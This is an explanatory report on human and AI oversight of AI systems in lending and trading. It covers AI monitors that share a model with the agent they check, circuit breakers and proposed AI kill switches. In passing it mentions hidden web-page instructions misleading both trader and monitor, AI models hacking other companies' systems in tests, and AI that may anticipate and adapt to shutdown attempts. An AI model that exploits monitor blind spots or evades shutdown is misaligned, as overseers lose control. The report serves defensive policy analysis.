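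Loan officers did worse with complicated applications, at the busiest times of day and in the half-hour before dinner. They also did worse when they knew the applicant, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were deciding at the end of a Friday, when weekly targets were due. Tiredness had a small effect, but complexity and tiredness together explained more of the differences in officers' results than either personal ties and targets or the information officers gathered.

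The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. This was partly intended, because the lender brought officers back after a cap on interest rates had led its AI to refuse too many applicants. The study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any losses that officers prevented by refusing applicants the AI would have accepted. It also has no control group, and the profit from following the AI is an estimate.

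| Experiment or study | What people could do | Where they helped | Where they did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues, 2023 experiment | Ignore the AI's grades | No clear gain | Earned less than by following the AI, and let its gender bias through |
| Costello and colleagues, 2018–19 experiment | Adjust credit limits | Private firms with little public information | Customers that several suppliers wanted |
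| Jansen and colleagues, car loans | Decide without the algorithm | No better than the algorithm on simple loans | Risky and complex loans |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 loans | Overrule the AI and change its terms | Cases with useful personal information | Complex cases, busy hours, personal ties and targets |

### How a human signature changes trust

People can trust AI advice more when someone else has approved it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks. A machine-learning model produced advice on investing in personal loans, and bankers had the final say. The bankers changed the type of advice considerably, but its average quality did not fall.

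Customers first made their own investment choices with money the researchers provided. They then received either the AI's advice, advice that bankers had revised with AI, or the revised advice labelled only as human. They followed the revised advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments, whether or not they knew AI was involved. A second experiment, conducted online, suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable without making them think the advice was better.

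In this case the added trust benefited customers, who earned more by following the advice. But a banker who assumes that the AI is right may approve a faulty recommendation without reading it. The banker's signature could then make the customer less likely to question the advice, because the customer may assume that the banker has checked it.

### What practitioners told the Bank of England

Financial firms have told the Bank of England that human approval is becoming harder to sustain. In its summary of roundtables with banks and insurers, the Bank wrote that the rise of agentic AI "challenged" the human-in-the-loop concept. The headline of Jakubowski (2026), *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, is stronger than the Bank's wording. Roundtable participants also said that the traditional way to validate a model, checking how it turns inputs into outputs, was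 no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI. Too few people in firms' risk departments had the necessary expertise.

In February 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium expected human approval to become "increasingly strained" as firms moved AI agents from back-office work to markets, according to the minutes. One member thought that the number and types of errors could become hard to detect, and that firms might need to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time instead of its results. Members also worried that agents would make decisions too quickly for staff to escalate a problem to someone authorised to use a kill switch. Some pointed out that switching off one system could disrupt payments across the financial system.

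The tone was similar in June, when members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this "may not be practical in all contexts", according to the Bank of England's record.

These are opinions, and the Bank did not publish who held them or how many agreed. Firms also have a commercial interest in lighter review because reviewers are expensive. But the Chinese lender's results support part of their argument. Its officers had half an hour for each application, far more than a person approving an agent's payments would have, and still did worse when they were busy.

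### Better alerts and useful reasons

Ranking alerts by likely severity can help people notice more faults without adding staff. If staff can investigate only 60 of a desk's 300 alerts, choosing at random would find 20% of the real faults on average, while a ranking that put 80% of them in the top 60 would let staff find that 80%. Grouping alerts that share a cause would also help. At Citigroup, a single mistaken trade produced 284 alerts within six seconds.

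However, a filter can remove important alerts. Citigroup's software hid most of its alerts about suspended orders. A desk can guard against this by reserving some investigations, perhaps five of the 60, for alerts chosen at random from the bottom of the list. If any of those reveal a real fault, the ranking needs to be improved.

Adding reasons to an alert has a less certain effect. In the pension experiment, a short rationale made no detectable difference to how far people followed the AI. The UK's FCA tested explanations of credit decisions on consumers, and its *Credit where credit is due* reports that their effect depended on the type of error. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions* reports that a list of the data used made it harder for people to spot incorrect data but helped them challenge flawed logic. In another experiment, people could overrule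 an AI that guessed from online biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. The AI's explanations did not improve their decisions or make them fairer, ScienceBlog reports.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task from scratch. A supervisor can check an alert that reads "sold 120,000 shares against an order for 100,000" in seconds if it links to both records. A paragraph about unusual market momentum may sound just as convincing but takes much longer to check.

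Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance on it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to question AI recommendations. Both methods take time, so they suit loans better than trading orders that are outdated within seconds. They could still help a trading firm decide whether to restart a system after an automatic limit has paused it.

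### Rehearsal and authority to stop

Rehearsals can reveal problems that written procedures would not, such as an expired password or a manager who cannot be reached. According to the June minutes of the AI Consortium, members suggested wargaming, in which staff work through a simulated failure. They also proposed four steps for dealing with a faulty AI system: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls prepared in advance.

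The third step matters most when time is short. Staff who agree beforehand that two matching signs are enough to pause a system will not have to argue about whether to pause it while it is losing money. The firm can time each step separately in a rehearsal to see where the delay arises.

A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability, though. The formula used earlier for tests of an agent also applies to its supervisors. If staff stop the system in time in all four of a year's quarterly drills, their true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. After 20 successful drills, it could still be as high as 14%. Staff may also do better in a drill they expect than on an ordinary working day.

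Training does not help a supervisor who fears being punished for a needless stop. Without the £5,000 penalty in the earlier example, the supervisor would lose the main reason to wait but would also have no personal reason to avoid needless stops. A firm could instead protect supervisors from punishment for any stop that followed the agreed evidence, and have someone outside the trading desk judge whether it did.

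Incentives affected the Chinese lender's officers as well. In July 2024 the lender began to count defaults explicitly when it assessed its officers, and the harm from personal ties and targets mostly shrank. But the change gave them no more time or attention, and complexity and tiredness then did more harm, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

### AI systems that watch other AI systems

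An AI monitor can read every order without getting tired and respond before a person could open an alert. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* proposes that several AI agents audit advice, partly because people tend to accept advice without checking it.

An AI monitor is less effective when it uses the same underlying model as the trading agent it checks. Suppose a trading agent makes 1,000 serious errors in a year, and a monitor built on an unrelated model catches 90% of them and misses 100. If the firm instead builds the monitor on the agent's own model, and 600 of the errors come from a misreading that both share, the monitor accepts all 600. It catches 90% of the other 400, so it misses 640 in total.

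The firm might not discover this in testing. If engineers test the monitor with wrong prices and duplicated orders, it could still catch 90% of them, because these mistakes don't depend on the shared misreading. The tests need to include errors that the trading agent has made.

Using a different supplier's model as the monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the trader's model. Wang and Saxena's three language models all sold in response to the same fake headline, so any one of them might have approved another's sale. Hidden instructions in a web page could also mislead both the trader and the monitor if both read it. A monitor can trust its own tools too much, a problem that *Trusting the Tool* investigates in AI systems that check code.

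A simple program that compares total sales with the original order has none of these weaknesses, because it does not interpret the news. It would miss an agent selling the wrong company's shares, so a firm may want both kinds of monitor. Neither would detect an error that spreads slowly across many firms while each firm's figures look normal. Members of the AI Consortium warned in June that such errors may become visible only when someone compares data from several firms.

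## Market-wide trading halts and the proposed AI kill switch

When an error spreads across many firms, a supervisor at one firm can stop only that firm's part in it. An exchange can pause trading for all its members, and exchanges in several countries do so automatically when prices move too far. The Bank of England has asked whether markets that use AI agents need something similar.

### How existing halts work

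On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) names two automated practices that contributed: programme trading and portfolio insurance (selling as prices fall). US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers the next year. In the flash crash of 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% without triggering a halt, because the lowest threshold was then 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading so late in the day. Regulators later approved lower thresholds based on the broader S&P 500.

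| Fall from the previous day's close | Index level, if it closed at 6,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts do not apply after 3:25 pm, because the market closes at 4 pm. A halt stops trading in shares on every US exchange, and in share options and index futures.

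Individual shares have price bands. Most large US shares may trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $50 can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. If the lowest offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes. The exchange does the same if the highest bid stays at the top of the band for 15 seconds. Smaller companies' shares generally have wider bands.

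Trading restarts with an auction of the orders that traders placed during the halt. The exchange picks the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose the retailer's shares from the earlier example stopped trading at £4.65:

| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would sell | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4.60 | 900,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| £4.70 | 700,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
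| £4.80 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| £4.90 | 350,000 | 800,000 | 350,000 |

The shares reopen at £4.80. Without the pause, hurried sellers would have sold to whoever was bidding at that moment, perhaps well below £4.65. But if few buyers place orders during the pause, the auction sets a lower price.

In a 1991 model by Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, buyers who think a share is cheap may still stay away in a crash because they cannot tell what price they will get when their order goes through. A halt followed by an auction reduces this uncertainty.

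People set the thresholds for a market-wide halt in advance and a computer applies them, so nobody has to make the difficult decision to stop a falling market. People use their judgement after trading stops. In a 15-minute halt, a fund's staff can check whether the news is true, talk to their lender and decide whether to buy. They could not have done any of this in the five-second pause of 2010.

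Some countries have no rule for market-wide trading halts. The London Stock Exchange pauses trading in individual shares but has no automatic halt tied to an index. A market-wide AI halt would therefore be a bigger change in London than in New York.

### What happened when trading stopped

The 7% threshold stopped the US market four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic.

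| Date | Start of the halt (US Eastern) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold, but on three of the four days it closed below its level when trading halted. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. However, exchanges had helped design the rules, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without halts. The index reached its low on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve announced large-scale support for corporate borrowing. This fits the earlier point that a pause helps only if someone uses it to lend or buy.

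Halts in single securities worked less well on 24 August 2015. Shares fell sharply at the opening, after heavy losses in China. The S&P 500 never fell by the 7% that triggers a market-wide halt, but the price bands set off 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. These funds hold many shares and themselves trade like a share. Their prices normally stay close to the value of their holdings because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many shares had not opened or had stopped trading, so arbitrageurs could not work out what the funds were worth. One fund that tracked the S&P 500 companies fell by more than 40% at its lowest, far more than its holdings did.

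Some of the halts interrupted price recoveries because the bands depended on the low prices of the previous few minutes. Exchanges later changed how securities reopen, so the range of permitted auction prices widens in steps until enough buyers and sellers can trade.

In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order data to measure the effect of pausing trading in a single share. They found that pauses tend to break a price trend and help the market find a new price, but that prices swung more after a pause and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

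### The magnet effect

A halt can also change behaviour before it happens. If traders fear that a halt will stop them from selling, they may rush to sell first, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Let c be what it costs a fund to sell now instead of waiting, D the cost of being trapped by a halt, and h the chance of a halt before the fund would otherwise have sold. Selling early pays when:

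hD > c, or h > c/D

Suppose selling now costs a fund £20,000, and being trapped by a halt for the rest of the day would cost it £200,000 because it would miss a margin call. The fund should sell once it thinks the chance of a halt is 10%. Its sale lowers the price, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else, and funds that would have waited for a 12% or 15% chance then sell too. If the halt would last only five minutes and being trapped would cost £25,000, the fund should wait until the chance reaches 80%. Short halts should therefore have a weaker magnet effect than long ones.

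Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, and later models also show that the effect is possible. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues modelled investors who disagree about a stock's prospects and trade to share risk. In their model, a circuit breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile, which makes a halt more likely.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where a share could not move more than 7% in a day. They found a magnet effect near the upper limit, with prices accelerating as they approached it, but only weak evidence of one near the lower limit, where panic selling would appear. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to an auction of about five minutes. This difference matches the formula's prediction, although the two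 markets differ in many other ways. The US halts of March 2020 add little evidence, because three of the four came within about five minutes of the opening.

The best-known evidence for the magnet effect comes from China. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. The index fell 5% that day, and its loss reached 7% about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the same drop after the pause took about two minutes, and the market closed after about 15 minutes of trading in total. The regulator withdrew the breaker that evening and said it had produced a magnet effect.

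The breaker's design made a rush to sell likely, because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart and anyone still holding shares when the index was down 7% had to keep them overnight. But investors also had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The index fell about another 5% on 11 January, when the breaker was no longer in force. The breaker probably sped up the selling, but it cannot explain all of it.

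### A crash without a common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many exchanges, with no circuit breaker that covers them all. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and Bitcoin's price fell by more than a tenth within hours. Many traders had borrowed to increase their bets. When a trader's collateral runs low, the exchange automatically closes, or liquidates, the position. According to the data firm CoinGlass, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in 24 hours, a record at the time.

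Some exchanges ran short of buyers for these positions and began to close profitable traders' positions as well. This hurt traders who had bought a coin in one place and bet against it in another to cancel out the risk, because it left them with only the losing side of the trade. Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance later compensated customers who had used the token as collateral.

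The episode shows how much damage automatic rules can do when they keep running on unreliable prices. A market-wide halt would have given traders time to add collateral and compare prices. But it might also have set off a rush to sell before it began, so the episode does not prove that a halt would have reduced the losses.

### What the Bank of England has said

The idea of an AI kill switch for markets comes from Breeden's speech in June 2026, where she raised it cautiously. She said the work behind Project Logos, a simulated market of AI agents, could explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would restrict or halt all trading if AI models malfunctioned and prices collapsed. In the same sentence, she said it could also explore whether markets that use agents are resilient enough and whether an agent's goals could include public policy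 objectives. CNA reported the switches as a measure "under consideration", which is accurate only if it means a question for research.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote about AI on 30 September that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first", according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns*. Popowicz (2026) used the term "kill switch" in the headline *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, but Bailey's quoted words are broader. A point of intervention could be a halt in trading, a test that a model must pass before release, or a way to cut off one firm's agent. Bailey expected models to behave in unforeseen ways even after testing, and thought formal regulation might follow, as quoted in The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of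 England governor* (2026).

That day, the Financial Policy Committee said that incidents in which AI models hacked other companies' systems during tests reinforced its calls for firms to prepare for AI-related cyber and operational risks, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. The committee also reviewed a July fall in AI companies' shares, which investors had made worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. The fall did not spread to core markets.

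These statements do not give a detailed plan for an AI halt. Breeden's speech does not specify what would trigger a halt, which systems it would cover, or who could order it. Regulators elsewhere are also interested in the idea. Gillian Tett's *كيف يمكننا مواجهة المخاطر المالية للذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, a newspaper column in Arabic translation, reports that leading regulators are quietly moving towards monitoring what AI models produce and adding guardrails such as kill switches, because they doubt that anyone can fully explain how the models reach their decisions.

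### What would trigger an AI halt

A price move alone can trigger a circuit breaker, but before halting trading because of "faulty AI models", someone must also determine the cause of the move. In the first minutes of a crash, a model's error can look just like a sensible response to bad news.

An authority could instead measure how alike the systems' orders are. Suppose the trigger is at least 70 of 100 AI systems selling in the same minute. If each system independently had an even chance of buying or selling, this would happen by chance in about one minute in 25,000, or once every 50 trading days in London. Real systems read the same news, so it would happen far more often, and many of these alarms would come on days when selling was reasonable.

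A known fault in a model is a better trigger for the kill switch than a price move, because regulators could act before prices change. For example, if a supplier discovers that an overnight update makes its model misread company accounts, regulators could suspend the trading systems that use the model. This would be narrower than a market-wide halt, but it would depend on suppliers reporting faults quickly.

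Danielsson warns that AI may anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt to them. A trading system could do this without any concept of a shutdown. If halts in its training data trapped traders who waited to sell, it would learn to sell earlier, a form of the magnet effect. AI systems might also identify the threshold and the best moment to sell more accurately than people do.

### Stopping all trading or only AI systems

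Stopping only the AI systems sounds less disruptive than stopping everyone, but it could make a crash worse. In the earlier formula, k is the selling that a 1% fall forces, divided by the selling needed to move the price by 1%. Let a be the AI systems' share of forced selling and b their share of the market's capacity to buy. If they all stop:

new k = k(1 − a)/(1 − b)

The fall shrinks only if a is larger than b. With k at 0.5 and a first fall of 2%:

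| AI share of forced selling (a) | AI share of buying capacity (b) | New k | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | No stop | 0.5 | 4% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 60% | 70% | 0.67 | 6% |

The formula overstates the benefit of an AI-only stop, because a firm must still meet its margin calls after its AI system is stopped, and staff may then sell by hand. Few trading firms yet let agents decide trades, so a and b are both small and an AI-only stop would currently change little. If AI systems become important market makers, b could grow faster than a. A halt in all trading avoids this problem because buyers and sellers stop together.

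A market-wide halt also avoids having to decide which orders come from AI. EU and UK rules already require investment firms to record which person or algorithm made each trading decision, but these records do not distinguish an AI agent from a fixed algorithm. An agent may choose what to sell and pass the order to a fixed algorithm, or it may recommend a sale that a trader approves with one click. Legal 500 notes that most agents in the latest Bank of England survey only support people's decisions, so the records would attribute any trade they influenced to a person. If regulators stopped only orders labelled as AI, firms would have a reason to keep a person nominally in charge to avoid the label.

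Danielsson suggests that supervisors keep a dashboard showing which models firms use, where the models run, what they do and when they change. It would also show how much firms depend on the same suppliers. With this information, an authority could find every trading desk that used a faulty model. The dashboard would not cover small investors' agents unless brokers reported them.

Cutting off a model at its supplier would be faster, but it would affect much more than trading, because a bank may use the same model to detect fraud or answer customers. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and that they should revoke one agent's access without touching the rest. ThoughtSpot sells AI software and so has an interest in this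 approach, but revoking one agent's access is also less disruptive when the fault lies with that agent alone.

### Who decides, and across which borders

An exchange can act within seconds but sees only the orders sent to it, while a central bank has a wider view but fewer powers. Agustín Carstens, the former head of the BIS, thinks most financial threats from AI are outside central banks' regulatory reach, Tett reports. Ministers could give themselves the power to shut AI down, but the British government rejected a proposal by Lord Clement-Jones to add an AI kill switch to a cyber security bill. It argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere, TechRadar reports.

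The exchange's computers could automatically pause trading for 15 minutes, and a named official would decide before the pause ended whether to extend it. Like a supervisor at a firm, that official would find it easier to act if the criteria were agreed in advance, because people would notice a needless halt but not a crash that a halt had prevented.

Investors can get around a national trading halt by trading abroad. Many large British companies also have shares or share certificates that trade in New York. If London halted trading and New York did not, worried investors could sell in New York, and London would reopen at a lower price. Subrahmanyam's model predicted this kind of shift from a halted market to a smaller one that stays open. Foreign exchange and cryptocurrencies have no single exchange to close.

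Bailey told the G20 in August that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He has since called for more international testing and for access to the latest models from US companies, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*, which also reports that President Trump has rejected global oversight of those companies. In June, the leaders of the G7 countries asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks further, but that request is far from an agreement on who may stop trading and when.

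### How trading would restart

The auction that reopens trading usually works because people reconsider during the halt. But an AI system that misread a headline at 10:00 may misread it again at 10:15. If nobody has corrected the fault, the auction only gathers the same mistaken orders.

A halt on AI trading systems would therefore need a condition for their return as well as a time limit. A firm might have to show that its system responds sensibly to the news that triggered the selling, or switch to an earlier version. An exchange could also let systems back in stages, with a low cap on each one's sales at first. Market makers should probably return early, because an auction without them would have fewer buyers.

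Every extra condition for reopening the market lengthens the halt, and longer halts have a stronger magnet effect. The authorities could avoid this by reopening quickly and keeping only the faulty model suspended, provided they know which model it is.

### When firms cannot work without the system

Danielsson's main objection to a kill switch is that firms may come to depend on AI to function, so switching it off could add to the disruption. A circuit breaker stops only trading, while a bank's computers continue to calculate its risks and monitor its payments. A bank that lost its AI systems in a crisis might no longer know its own financial position. Danielsson adds that many AI systems at different institutions interact, so the effects of switching some of them off are hard to predict.

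The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier told central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole in August that existing circuit breakers buy time for people to regain a common understanding of events. Where AI agents do most of the trading, however, he said a kill switch could "trigger more chaos" because a sudden stop cuts off hedges, according to American Banker's *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole*. Suppose a market maker has sold share options and holds £20 million of shares to offset the risk. After the price falls 3%, it needs only £14 million of shares. If an AI-only stop has shut down the system that would sell the excess, and the market keeps trading, each further 1% fall costs the firm £60,000. Some crypto traders similarly lost half of their hedges in October 2025, but because of exchanges' liquidation rules rather than an AI shutdown.

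The objection is weaker today because AI agents rarely perform essential functions, but it will grow stronger as firms hand over more work to them. Danielsson does not believe firms will keep promises never to use AI for a given task, or always to keep a person in the loop, if using AI would save them enough money. Regulators who want a usable kill switch would do better to require it before firms dismantle the alternatives to AI.

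Partial limits address some of the objection. An exchange could leave AI systems running but cap how much each may sell in a minute. Letting systems place only orders that reduce their own firm's risk would not stop a cascade, because a fund that sells to meet a margin call is reducing its own risk, and those sales push the price down.

Trading could also slow down without stopping. If the market switched to one auction a minute when prices became unstable, ten rounds of forced selling would take at least ten minutes instead of perhaps ten seconds. Market makers could still adjust their hedges once a minute, and staff would have time to notice a fault. The slower pace alone would not reduce the total fall in prices, because firms would still face margin calls.

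The most direct reply is a tested fallback, a simpler system that takes over when the AI stops. The Bank of England is already working with banks on something similar for cyber attacks. CNA's *Banks need 'bare metal' recovery in face of AI risks* reports that in October Breeden called for "bare metal" recovery options for core services, which are entirely independent of a bank's main technology and can start up if it fails. In her June speech, she also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's banks arranged to do in 2022.

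A trading firm's fallback could be a fixed algorithm that cancels open orders, keeps existing hedges in place and opens no new positions. The firm could run it for an hour every few months to check that it works. The firm would also need people who understand the algorithm, but Danielsson expects automation to remove many of the junior risk and operations jobs where staff learn this. If many firms switched to similar algorithms at once, they could also trade alike.

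Danielsson's own proposal would add support to a falling market instead of removing systems from it. Central banks usually keep their crisis plans vague and decide case by case, but he argues that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. He suggests facilities that have public rules and start automatically, for example when prices have fallen by a set amount. If the central bank publicly committed to stepping in at a 10% fall, AI systems would have no reason to settle on strategies that pay only if prices fall further. In the formula, such support lowers k, which a halt alone cannot do.

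Firms might borrow more if they expected a rescue. Danielsson thinks a good design could keep this moral hazard low, but he accepts that a poor one would encourage gaming. Brunnermeier is more wary of publishing rules in advance, arguing that AI will predict central banks' moves well enough to exploit them, which makes a case for more secrecy, according to Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026). Secrecy would make a threshold harder to exploit, but it would also remove the assurance that Danielsson relies on to stop the selling.

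## Whether intervention can prevent failures shared by many firms

A market-wide halt takes effect only after prices have fallen. If supervisors at individual firms caught their own systems' errors before then, a halt might not be needed.

### The case for good override at every firm

Suppose 100 funds use the same model, which misreads a headline, and the funds' sales would lower a share's price by 2%. If each fall forces sales that cause another fall 80% as large, the total fall is 10%. Now suppose every fund has a supervisor with a 90% chance of completing each of the four steps of an override. Each supervisor has a 66% chance of stopping the sale in time, so on average only 34 funds sell. The first fall shrinks to about 0.7% and the total to 3.4%, even if nobody can stop the forced sales.

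Override could also make firms that share a model act less alike, because their traders think independently. A trader at one fund might open the news article, while a trader at another might happen to know the company. A firm that avoids a loss receives no margin call, so it does not pass the loss on.

This calculation assumes that supervisors make unrelated mistakes. If they do, the number of funds that sell will almost always be between 20 and 50. If all 100 supervisors instead read the same convincing explanation from the model and succeed or fail together, the average is still 34 funds, but there is a 34% chance that all 100 sell. Real supervisors fall somewhere between these two cases, because they work for different firms but all watch the same price and may use the same monitoring software.

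Human override also corrects only errors, so even perfect supervisors would allow sales that make sense for their own firm. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee now treats the collective behaviour of autonomous systems as a concern alongside each firm's own controls.

### When many firms stop at once

Firms can also stop their systems together, and this does the most harm when the firms are market makers. Suppose ten equal market makers absorb a large sell order and the price falls by 1%. If eight of them then withdraw, the remaining two have a fifth of the original capacity. An identical order now lowers the price by about 5%, assuming that the price move is inversely proportional to depth, the amount that market makers stand ready to buy. With N equal market makers, of which W withdraw, and a price move of m when all are present:

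price move = m × N/(N − W)

| Market makers that withdraw, out of ten | Price move from the same order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.25% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 9 | 10% |

A 5% move may exceed the limits of the last two market makers, whose systems then pause as well. No firm has made a mistake, since each paused in response to an unusually large price move, as many trading firms did in the 2010 flash crash.

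The formula is rough. The fall would be larger if the remaining market makers demanded much lower prices for taking on so much risk, and smaller if other investors started buying.

Better alarms at each firm do not necessarily help. Suppose each of ten market makers has an alarm that sounds needlessly on 5% of days, and each firm stops trading whenever its alarm sounds. If the alarms are independent, eight or more firms will stop on the same day about once in 600 million days. If all the alarms respond to the same price move, all ten firms will stop together on one day in 20.

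The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (2025) argues that AI systems smooth out small price moves in calm markets but act quickly and together under stress. It says this lowers day-to-day volatility but makes extreme moves more likely and more severe. Simultaneous stops could then become more common, because firms that base their pause thresholds on recent price moves will all set lower ones after a calm year.

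Varied thresholds would help. Suppose the ten market makers pause after one-minute moves of 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10%. The first order moves the price by 1%, and only one firm pauses. An order of the same size a minute later moves the price by 1.1%, too little to make another firm pause. However, the firm with the 10% threshold takes much more risk than its competitors and has little reason to volunteer.

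Partial stops would also help. If each of the eight firms halved the amount it was willing to buy instead of withdrawing, the market would keep 60% of its capacity, and the second order would move the price by about 1.7% rather than 5%.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

The August 2007 losses among funds that picked shares with statistical models show how sensible decisions to cut risk can combine. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo lacked the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple, broadly similar strategy. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. Because the two sides were equal in size, a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on the strategy's returns.

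| Date in August 2007 | Return without borrowing | Return with $8 of positions per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| 8 | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| 9 | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| 10 | +5.9% | +23.7% |

A fund following the version in the last column would have lost about 25% by the evening of 9 August. If it had kept its positions for one more day, its loss would have shrunk to about 7%.

In Khandani and Lo's account, the losses began when at least one large fund sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. In a later study, they used records of individual trades to simulate a simple market-making strategy, which lost money that week but made money before and after. They concluded that market makers had probably also withdrawn capital, starting on 8 August, which would have made each sale move prices further.

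Managers at these funds had hours or days to think, far longer than a supervisor of a fast trading system would have. The extra time did not solve the problem, because three days of unexplained losses gave managers good reason to think the model had stopped working. Closing the positions on 9 August would have locked in a fund's loss and added to other funds' losses, even though it would have looked prudent in the fund's records. Managers needed to know how many other funds were selling similar shares, and no fund could see that. Some may have had to sell anyway because their lenders wanted cash.

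The evidence is indirect. Simulated losses that match the timing of a mass sale do not identify the sellers or their reasons.

### The argument that monitoring comes too late

Monitoring might not help with some failures, even if the monitor could see every firm. In their preliminary paper on agents that share a foundation model, Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible failure.

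Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula banks use to estimate losses on loans. A bank multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan it would lose and by the amount owed. With a 2% chance of default, a 60% loss and a loan of £100,000, the expected loss is £1,200. For an AI agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how far the harm reaches.

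People can reduce the harm from most errors by noticing them early or reversing them. But Nagaraj and Lee assume that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, so people can only make it less likely in advance. They extend this to a system that runs continuously by assuming commit-exogeneity, which in effect means that monitoring does not change whether the irreversible action goes ahead. The chance of an eventual catastrophe is then the same under every monitoring policy.

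A simplified version shows how much depends on the assumption. Let h be the average number of irreversible failures a year without monitoring, q the share that monitoring intercepts, and T the number of years:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − e^(−h(1 − q)T)

Suppose h is 0.01, or one failure a century on average. If monitoring intercepts no failures, the chance of one within ten years is 9.5%. Halving h, for example by removing a dangerous ability from the agents, lowers the chance to 4.9%. If h stayed at 0.01 but monitoring could intercept 90% of failures, the chance would drop to 1%. Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion assumes that q is zero. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion follows closely from that assumption, so its practical importance depends on which financial events have a q near zero.

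### Which financial events fit the assumptions

Nagaraj and Lee's argument holds only if an action is both irreversible and impossible to intercept. But some irreversible actions can be intercepted. For example, a bank can hold a payment that it could not recover after sending it.

| Event | Can someone stop it once it has begun? | Can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm sells a large order in pieces | Yes, between pieces | Rarely |
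| 100 agents sell within the same second | A person cannot, but an automatic limit can | Only trades at plainly erroneous prices |
| An agent pays a fraudster | Yes, if the bank holds the payment | Often not |
| An agent makes a cryptocurrency transfer | Not after the network has confirmed it | Only if the recipient agrees |
| An agent sends customers' data to a criminal | Not after the data has left | No |
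| Customers run on a bank | Yes, with emergency loans or a guarantee | Rarely, once regulators have closed the bank |

The argument applies best to stolen data and confirmed cryptocurrency transfers. If the same flaw led agents at 50 banks to leak customer records, using a kill switch a minute later would not undo the leaks.

If AI agents at many firms sell within a second, people cannot prevent the first fall in prices. But the later rounds of forced selling take time, so monitoring can still prevent much of the damage.

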